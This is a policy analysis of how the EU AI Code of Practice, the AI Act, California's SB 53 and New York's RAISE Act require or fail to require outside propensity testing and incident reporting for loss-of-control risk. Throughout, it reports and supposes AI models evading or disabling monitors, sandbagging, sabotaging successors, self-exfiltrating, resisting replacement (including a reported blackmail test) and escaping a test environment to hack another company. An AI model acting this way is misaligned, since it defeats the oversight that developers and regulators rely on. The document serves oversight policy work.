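Under Appendix 2, a Signatory can skip outside tests for a risk if it can compare its new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment, with its Model Report received by the AI Office. The Signatory must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the Signatory's own models. For another company's model, the Signatory would need the parameters and all the other information required for a full assessment, so the reference will usually be one of its own models.

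The new model then has to meet these conditions:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the Signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The Signatory may disregard negligible error and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
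3. The Signatory knows of no difference, including in propensities, that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

A Signatory could include a benchmark that measures misbehaviour, such as how often a model lies under pressure. But the Code's allowance for minor "increases in capabilities" suggests that the drafters were thinking of capability scores. If so, only the last condition explicitly covers propensities.

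Suppose a developer puts a large model through the full assessment and then trains a smaller one to do office work cheaply. The smaller model scores lower on every benchmark. But the developer rewarded it more heavily for finishing tasks, and it has become more inclined to switch off checks that slow it down. If nobody has tested for this, the developer knows of no difference in propensities and can skip the outside test that might have found one.

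A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference model even if its propensities were never tested, in which case the new model only has to be no worse than an untested one. The Code also leaves it unclear whether a model that went through a reduced assessment can itself become a reference. If it can, small changes in behaviour could add up over several releases without outside testers checking for them.

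The Code includes several safeguards. The Signatory must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's own risks are unacceptable, and it must explain in the new model's Model Report how both models meet the criteria. If the reference model loses its status, for example because a harmful tendency comes to light, the Signatory has six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped. The newer model could still remain on the market without outside tests during that time.

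The most useful safeguard is a required safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty from a lack of information about the reference model. A developer can build a margin around a benchmark score by requiring the new model to score well below the reference, but it is hard to see how to do this for a propensity that nobody has measured. This is a good argument that a developer with no propensity data on either model should not be able to use the exemption for loss of control. The developer in the example also knew that it had changed the rewards, and arguably should have foreseen the effect. But the Code does not expressly require a propensity test here, and the developer is the first to judge whether its model qualifies.

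The exemption is unlikely to cover a developer's most capable new model, which will normally outperform its predecessors on benchmarks. It better fits smaller, cheaper models, which are less dangerous per task but may do far more tasks.

### When a developer finds no evaluator

A Signatory may also do without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint any who are qualified. It must have started searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

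This exception is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but the Code says little about why a developer might fail to appoint an evaluator. For example, evaluators might turn down a contract because the developer wants to restrict what they publish. Appendix 3.4 at least gives them a standard to cite on access and time, and the developer must justify the missing tests to the AI Office.

### Could outside capability tests be enough?

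For loss of control, a Signatory could probably meet the literal wording of Appendix 3.5 with outside capability tests alone. The appendix requires outsiders to conduct the evaluations that Measure 3.2 describes, so the same ambiguous "and/or" applies to them. The appendix also sets no minimum number of outside tests. For example, if a testing firm gives a model tools and a cloud account and finds that it cannot copy itself to another server, the firm has conducted an evaluation relevant to loss of control.

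Even if Measure 3.2 requires propensity tests for this risk, outsiders do not necessarily have to run them. The Code does not specify how insiders and outsiders should divide the work, so the developer's own staff could test propensities while outsiders test only capabilities.

The case for outside propensity tests is stronger when the developer's argument for release depends on the model behaving well. An outside capability test is enough to check a Signatory's claim that its model is too weak to evade oversight, but not a claim that the model could evade oversight and does not try to. Without an outside propensity test, the AI Office has to take the developer's word for the second claim, which independent testing is presumably partly meant to avoid.

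Like the developer's own testers, outside capability testers have to guard against sandbagging, but doing so would not show whether the model resists changes to its goals or seeks power.

The AI Office could resolve the question through guidance. It has already worked on the related problem of how much testing to demand. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced a study, which the AI Office co-wrote, on getting useful information about risks without imposing too great a burden. A sensible rule would have outsiders test whichever claim the developer relies on most, so weak models would not need the more expensive propensity tests.

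### What the AI Office learns about outside tests

Under Measure 7.4, a Signatory's Model Report must include any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the Signatory does not have to endorse them. A Signatory that used an external evaluator must explain its choice on the basis of the qualification criteria, and one that used none must show which exception applied.

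In the Model Report, the Signatory must also describe the access and resources that its own team and the outside testers received, or have the outsiders send their part directly to the AI Office. It must state whether and how the outsiders' input affected the decision to release the model. An official could therefore notice if the developer's staff had read the model's reasoning while the outsiders had seen only its answers, or if every outside test for loss of control was a capability test, and ask why.

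The public may learn much less. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The summaries must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not require them to say who tested the model or what access they had. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

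### Access for researchers after release

Under Measure 3.5, Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning traces of both, where these exist. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement too. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

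This measure may be the best opportunity in the Code for outside propensity research. In a pre-release evaluation, the developer and the evaluator typically agree in a contract on what to test. After release, a researcher with access could study whether a model sabotages its replacement, even if the developer would have preferred another test of the model's hacking skills. The results come too late for the original release decision, but the developer must update its Model Report if a finding seriously undermines its case. The measure does not entitle these researchers to activations, gradients or a computing budget, so they may struggle to detect rare behaviour.

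A Signatory may not retaliate against researchers who publish unwelcome findings by taking legal or technical action, such as suing them or closing their accounts. In return, researchers must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the Signatory's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days after the Signatory learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

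The protection covers only independent external evaluators, and the Code does not provide a remedy if a Signatory breaks its promise. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, has called for robust "safe harbour" provisions (legal protection for good-faith testing) in future versions of the Code, along with fuller guidance on external evaluations.

Signatories must themselves also monitor their models after release, and may track propensities when they do. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office explained how evidence of real-world use and behaviour can complement tests before release. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce to keep signatories' use of the Code consistent. Such evidence is especially valuable for propensities, because a model in real use has fewer signs that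 it is being tested. But the developer holds the records of this use, and researchers' access under Measure 3.5 does not include them.

### What the Commission can do itself

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. These powers apply to non-signatories too.

- **Article 91:** demand documents and other information from a developer.
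- **Article 92:** evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so.
- **Article 93:** request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Article 101:** fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office began by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. A request for documents can reveal what a developer tested, but it cannot produce results for tests that nobody ran. Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. Developers largely apply their own criteria for what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and Martino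 Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Code partly requires this, since Signatories must keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give them to the AI Office on request. A decision not to run propensity tests would arguably qualify.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It can check compliance when the developer has provided insufficient information, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing before asking for access. The article does not limit these evaluations to capabilities.

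The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. The Commission's description of the panel's expertise covers evaluating capabilities but not propensities, although the description is a summary and several members study how models behave.

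The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for these evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and potentially more. This can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Testers may also be allowed to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working. They could then return an AI agent to the moment before it disabled a safety check, change one detail of the situation and see whether it disables the check again.

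The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The developer then cannot record the test scenarios and train on them. Evaluators working under the Code have only the developer's promise not to store or analyse their tests.

The Commission applies a separate independence test to the experts it appoints. It considers any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer concerned or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that tests models for Signatories under Appendix 3.5 could therefore find it harder to test for the Commission. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have had a recent contract, which is probably wise given how few organisations do this work. The Commission can choose from a standing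 list after an open call, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

The consequences of a bad result depend partly on whether the developer has broken the Act. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for safeguards under Article 93. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an apparent infringement of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. Failing to assess or mitigate a worrying propensity might be an infringement, but the propensity itself is not.

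The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, for ignoring an Article 93 measure, and for refusing access or giving misleading information. It must notify the developer of its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

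Skipping the Code's outside tests is not on this list, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission would also have to show that the developer failed in its duties under the Act. Refusing the Commission's own testers is a much clearer breach, so the Commission can enforce its power to test more easily than the Code's requirement to hire outside testers.

### Contracts for the Commission's own tests

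The AI Office has hired contractors to help with this work. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender for technical assistance on AI safety has six parts, one of which covers loss of control. The contractor for that part is to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, build evaluation tools, run complex tests such as red-teaming on request, and brief officials on new developments. The other parts cover CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, sociotechnical risks and software for testing AI agents.

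The Commission will keep the new tools private. This is useful for propensity tests, because a model trained on a published test may recognise it and change its behaviour. The tender does not specify whether the loss-of-control work must measure propensities, but scenarios for this risk are hard to write without considering them.

The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, or about €1.5 million per part if the AI Office divided it evenly. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped to prepare the Code, won the sociotechnical part. For the CBRN part, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work by a group of organisations that will also assess frontier models. If the loss-of-control contract is also worth about €1.5 million over three years, it will provide around €500,000 a year. That could pay for a small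 team and some good scenarios, but hardly for thorough propensity tests of every major release.

### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 workshop on these evaluations. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

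Embedded evaluators could see evidence of propensities that a short test before release would miss. The AI Office suggests that their access might include models the company uses only internally, logs of that use and records of incidents. If a coding model had tried to bypass its permissions during ordinary work, evaluators might find the attempt in the logs, without needing an artificial scenario that the model might recognise as a test.

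Working inside a company for months could also make evaluators less independent of it. The AI Office asks whether individual evaluators should rotate, and whether they should observe a "cooling-off" period between working for a developer and evaluating it, in either order. It also asks what evaluators should be free to publish, including about access the developer refused, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their reports. The Code does not mention embedded evaluation by name, but it requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. If the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as part of that standard, Signatories would find it harder to rely on a few weeks of black-box testing.

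## What California's SB 53 makes developers disclose

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, to follow what they publish, and to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing that risk. It does not require anyone outside the developer to test a model, for capabilities or propensities, so any pressure towards outside propensity tests has to come from publicity and the developers' own promises.

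### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from releasing it. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

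- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Evading control is SB 53's nearest equivalent to loss of control, but it is narrower than the Code's. Signatories of the Code have to treat loss of control as a risk for every model, whereas a developer covered by SB 53 could conclude that its model might well evade control and still find no catastrophic risk, because it expects the damage to stay below the law's threshold. The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If a model quietly weakened its successors' safety tests over a year, the eventual harm could be enormous, but it is unclear whether that would count as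 one incident.

Evading control depends on both capability and propensity, but the legislature's staff seem to have thought mainly about capability. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), their analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill passed, says that each item on the list "represents a capability" that would once have required expert knowledge. Yet most of its examples of loss of control concern what models did in tests when they had a choice. A model due for replacement copied itself over the new version, models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent, and Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee therefore had evidence about propensities, but the bill never uses the word "propensity".

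### The published framework

A "large frontier developer" is one that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework". Section 22757.12(a) lists ten subjects on which the framework must describe the developer's approach:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
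2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
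7. securing the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing all of this inside the company
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

Paragraph 2 covers only capabilities, and paragraph 3 bases safeguards on the results of the paragraph 2 assessments. A developer can therefore set thresholds, assess its model against them and apply safeguards without finding out what the model tends to do. The EU Code also bases its risk tiers on capabilities, but it mentions propensities as an optional addition.

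Paragraph 5 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of outside testers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood this to mean disclosing whether third parties are involved. The paragraph could also be read as a duty to use outside testers, on the argument that a developer can't describe how it uses third parties unless it uses some. The bill's history counts against that reading, because an earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and legislators removed the requirement.

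Paragraph 10 is the law's strongest basis for propensity testing, because it covers circumventing oversight, which is a behavior, and is not limited to capabilities. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the Code does not. A model that writes much of its developer's software may have many chances a day to disable a monitor, and it would be strange to assess that risk without considering how often the model would try. Still, the law does not prescribe a method, so a developer could rely on a capability test or on close monitoring instead.

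The law requires a developer to follow its framework, unlike an ordinary company policy, so a developer that promises an outside propensity test before each release and then skips one breaks the law. Fortune (2026) reported an early accusation of this kind. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its written framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

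This also rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises "third-party input where appropriate" is much harder to catch breaking its promise than one that promises an outside sabotage test for every model. A developer can also withdraw a promise. It must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

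### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version covers little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, plus a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
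- the results
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements

It can put all this in a system card, the document that most large developers already publish with a new model.

Under SB 53's item on third-party evaluators, a large developer that used none has to disclose that publicly. The EU Code doesn't require this, since Signatories' public summaries don't have to include who did the testing.

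However, SB 53 does not define a third-party evaluator. It sets no standard of independence, so a firm that earns most of its income from one developer counts. It also does not require the developer to disclose what access the evaluators had, so a developer could describe both a week of chatting with the model and two months with its reasoning traces as "third-party evaluation".

The report also covers only assessments the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework. If a research team finds in a side project that the model sometimes sabotages its work, the developer can argue that this result does not belong in the report.

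Under SB 53, a developer that shares a model mainly so that someone can evaluate it has not "deployed" it. The developer can therefore let outsiders test an unreleased model without publishing a report first.

### Confidential summaries about internal use

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models.

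If a developer knows that its model has tried to get around oversight during ordinary work, it would probably disclose this in these summaries. The public will not see them, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the office must restrict them to staff who specifically need them. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public. After legislators dropped that requirement, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that quarterly reporting was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries.

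Other parts of government may not see the internal-use summaries either. SB 53 expressly lets the office and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find such limits in state laws confusing, because assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

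Arnold and Llerena also describe a perverse incentive. If a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe how they assess internal risk and to follow that description, though the description can contain little detail.

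### Misleading statements, redactions and fines

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could plausibly justify redacting the exact scenarios used in a propensity test, because future models could learn to recognise them if they were published. Redacting how often the model misbehaved would be much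 harder to justify.

Violations carry a fine of up to $1 million each, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Business groups called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report and avoid misleading statements, but the fine does not apply to them.

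The attorney general will often depend on insiders to learn of violations. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out leaves out external auditors and red-teamers. An outside tester who discovers that a developer has misreported a propensity result therefore has less protection under SB 53 than a covered employee would.

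### A filing with no outside propensity test

Suppose a fictional developer, Tamarack, has annual revenue of $2 billion and releases an AI agent for office work. The model is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Tamarack's documents say this about control:

| Document | Tamarack's text |
|---|---|
| Framework: thresholds | "A model reaches our control threshold if, when instructed to, it can disable our monitoring software in half of its attempts." |
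| Framework: third parties | "We use outside experts where our staff lack the necessary knowledge. We assess control risks ourselves." |
| Framework: internal use | "A second model checks what our agents do on company systems, and staff review its alerts every day." |
| Transparency report: results | "The model disabled the monitoring software in 8% of attempts, so it did not reach the control threshold." |
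| Transparency report: third parties | "An outside firm tested the model's knowledge of biology. No third party assessed control risks." |
| Confidential summary | "We consider the catastrophic risk from internal use to be low, because the model is below our threshold and we monitor it closely." |

If these statements are true and Tamarack does what it describes, it has probably complied on this subject, even though nobody inside or outside the company has tested what the model tends to do.

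Tamarack must disclose that no outside party assessed loss-of-control risks, and a journalist or cautious customer could use that against it. It does not have to disclose that it ran no propensity tests. Readers have to infer that from the description of the results, and many will not know the difference between a model that can't disable a monitor and one that doesn't try.

It would be risky for Tamarack to write only that "third-party evaluators took part in our assessments". The statement doesn't give the extent of their involvement, and it could lead readers to think that the outside firm had examined control risks. A court might have to decide how much detail "extent" requires.

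Tamarack also couldn't safely claim that its model "does not try to evade oversight", because it has no tests to support this and would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. The ban on misleading statements thus discourages developers from making favorable claims about propensities they haven't measured, but it doesn't give them a reason to measure those propensities.

Suppose Tamarack's staff run a propensity test and find that the model tries to disable the monitor in 2% of ordinary tasks. If the framework provides for such tests, Tamarack must publish a summary of the result. If the framework doesn't mention them, Tamarack could arguably leave the result out, provided that the omission didn't make anything else it published misleading. It would also have to be careful about using the word "low" in its confidential summary. A developer that wants to test its model's propensities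 without publishing the results therefore has a reason to keep the tests out of its framework.

### Many leading models may fall below the threshold

All these duties apply to "frontier models", which the law defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

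The legislature wanted to cover "the very most advanced" systems and spare smaller companies behind the frontier. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more.

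Anthropic needs a framework if at least one of its models is above SB 53's threshold for frontier models. But the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk all concern frontier models, so SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to disclose whether outsiders tested a Claude model below the threshold. Any disclosure would be voluntary, which is roughly the situation SB 53 was meant to end. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside SB 53 even though its training compute is five times the EU's threshold.

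The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that more efficient training could reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general change which developers the law covers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* broadly defends the law but says its value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date.

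The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Training computation is hard for them to verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have assumed that SB 53 covered models that it didn't. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help for a while and would match the EU's threshold.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers use it as one basis for common limits. Kaplan sees some merit in it but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Loss might be a reasonable way to decide which models are capable enough to regulate, but it would be a poor measure of their propensities.

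### Why legislators chose disclosure

SB 53 is a compromise that followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required pre-release safety assessments and independent audits, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom objected that the bill ignored how and where people use a model, and wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

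Legislators may require the wrong tests if they act early, but they may act too late if they wait for strong evidence. Developers hold most of the evidence, so making them publish it should help legislators write better rules later. The experts compared the situation with that of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer.

The legislature also wrote in the bill's findings that the large developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Legislators also made political concessions, dropping the audits and reducing the fine in response to the bill's opponents.

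Critics think this left the law relying heavily on trust, with little verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the experts' own conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent bodies need to check companies' claims. The group warns that without a strong third-party verification requirement, the state may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases.

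This criticism is particularly strong for claims about propensities. Once a model is public, outsiders can check some claims about its capabilities by trying to get it to do the task. They would find it much harder to check a claim that the model never tampered with its developer's systems, because the evidence is in the developer's logs. The attorney general can compare a framework with a transparency report and notice that a promised test is missing. But even if the report includes the test, neither document has to show whether the test's scenarios gave the model a realistic opportunity to misbehave.

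Singer and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trust but Verify*. They describe SB 53 as a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policies, but accept that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". That seems a fair defence of SB 53 as a beginning. But the law still gives the state no power to test a model itself or to send in someone who can, so California can verify much less than the AI Office can in Europe. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. By then OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was asking California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

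### New York, enforcement and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The main difference for testing is that New York will have a regulator that can write rules. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, share enforcement with the attorney general. The office might be able to make developers report more about outside tests or propensities without a new statute, whereas California would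 probably have to amend SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's main enforcement action in 2026 relied on older laws. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public material. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face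 hack*). Federal action could still limit SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". As of September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law that could replace SB 53.

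## When loss-of-control behaviour must be reported as an incident

SB 53 and the Code both give developers considerable choice over which tests to run, but the duty to report an incident begins with something a model did. If a model deceives its developer or hacks another company, the developer may have to report the propensity this shows, even if it has never run a propensity test. Whether the developer must report it depends on how each rule defines an incident.

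### The two reporting duties

The California Legislature lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

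The first three kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that legislators added the condition of death or bodily injury to the first and third kinds late in the process. SB 53 also leaves "loss of control" undefined. If a model copied its own weights to a foreign server and nobody could shut the copy down, the developer would not have to report it under the first or third kind unless someone was hurt.

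Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers "serious incidents" and sets deadlines according to the harm.

| | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every frontier developer, large or small | Signatories |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
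| Start of the deadline | The developer discovers the incident | The Signatory learns that its model was involved |
| Suspected involvement | Not mentioned | Counts if reasonably likely |
| Follow-up | An amended report is optional | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved; final report within 60 days after that |

The 24-hour warning in California goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.

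The Code expressly counts self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a model that copied itself abroad would have to be reported within five days even if nobody was hurt. Self-exfiltration means a model accessing or transferring its own weights or related assets from secure storage. An agent that gets out of a test environment has not necessarily done this, because it may only be sending commands to outside computers while its weights stay where they were.

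The Code also requires a much fuller explanation than California does. A Californian report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A Signatory must eventually supply a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. This analysis is the part most likely to reveal a propensity, because it should help officials tell whether harmful behaviour came from the model itself or from a badly written instruction.

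SB 53 also lets any member of the public notify the Office of Emergency Services of an incident, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. Signatories must tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels.

### Why California excludes some tests

Only the fourth kind of incident in SB 53 requires no injury or damage, so it is the only one that a propensity alone could trigger. It covers only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so deception inside such an evaluation is exempt. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reads the provision the same way.

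The exclusion is probably meant to avoid penalising testing. Testers often try hard to make a model deceive them, and good testers will sometimes succeed. If every success counted as a critical safety incident, a developer that tested thoroughly would have to file many reports and would look less safe than one that ran no tests.

SB 53's incident system misses the results of well-designed deception tests. If a developer ran 1,000 trials to see whether its model would hide sabotage from a monitor, and the model did so in 600, the result would be alarming but would not count as an incident. The public would learn of it only if the developer's framework provided for the test or the developer chose to publish the result.

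However, the exclusion does not cover all tests, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. If a model falsifies its activity log during a test of its hacking skills that was not designed to elicit deception, the developer probably cannot rely on the exclusion. The exclusion depends on the test's purpose, regardless of whether the model thought it was being tested. Open-ended audits are harder to classify because they are designed to find any bad behaviour.

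The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is also unclear, because SB 53 does not specify what the risk must have increased from. The baseline could be a model that does not deceive its developer, or it could be what the developer already believed about this model. Under the second reading, a developer that had seen the same deception in its tests could argue that the real incident demonstrated no increase in risk. The first reading makes more sense, because the second would let a developer avoid reporting an incident by pointing to a warning it had kept to itself.

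### Near misses under the Code

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not need its own report. However, a Signatory reporting a serious incident must include connected patterns from its post-release monitoring, which can include data on near misses.

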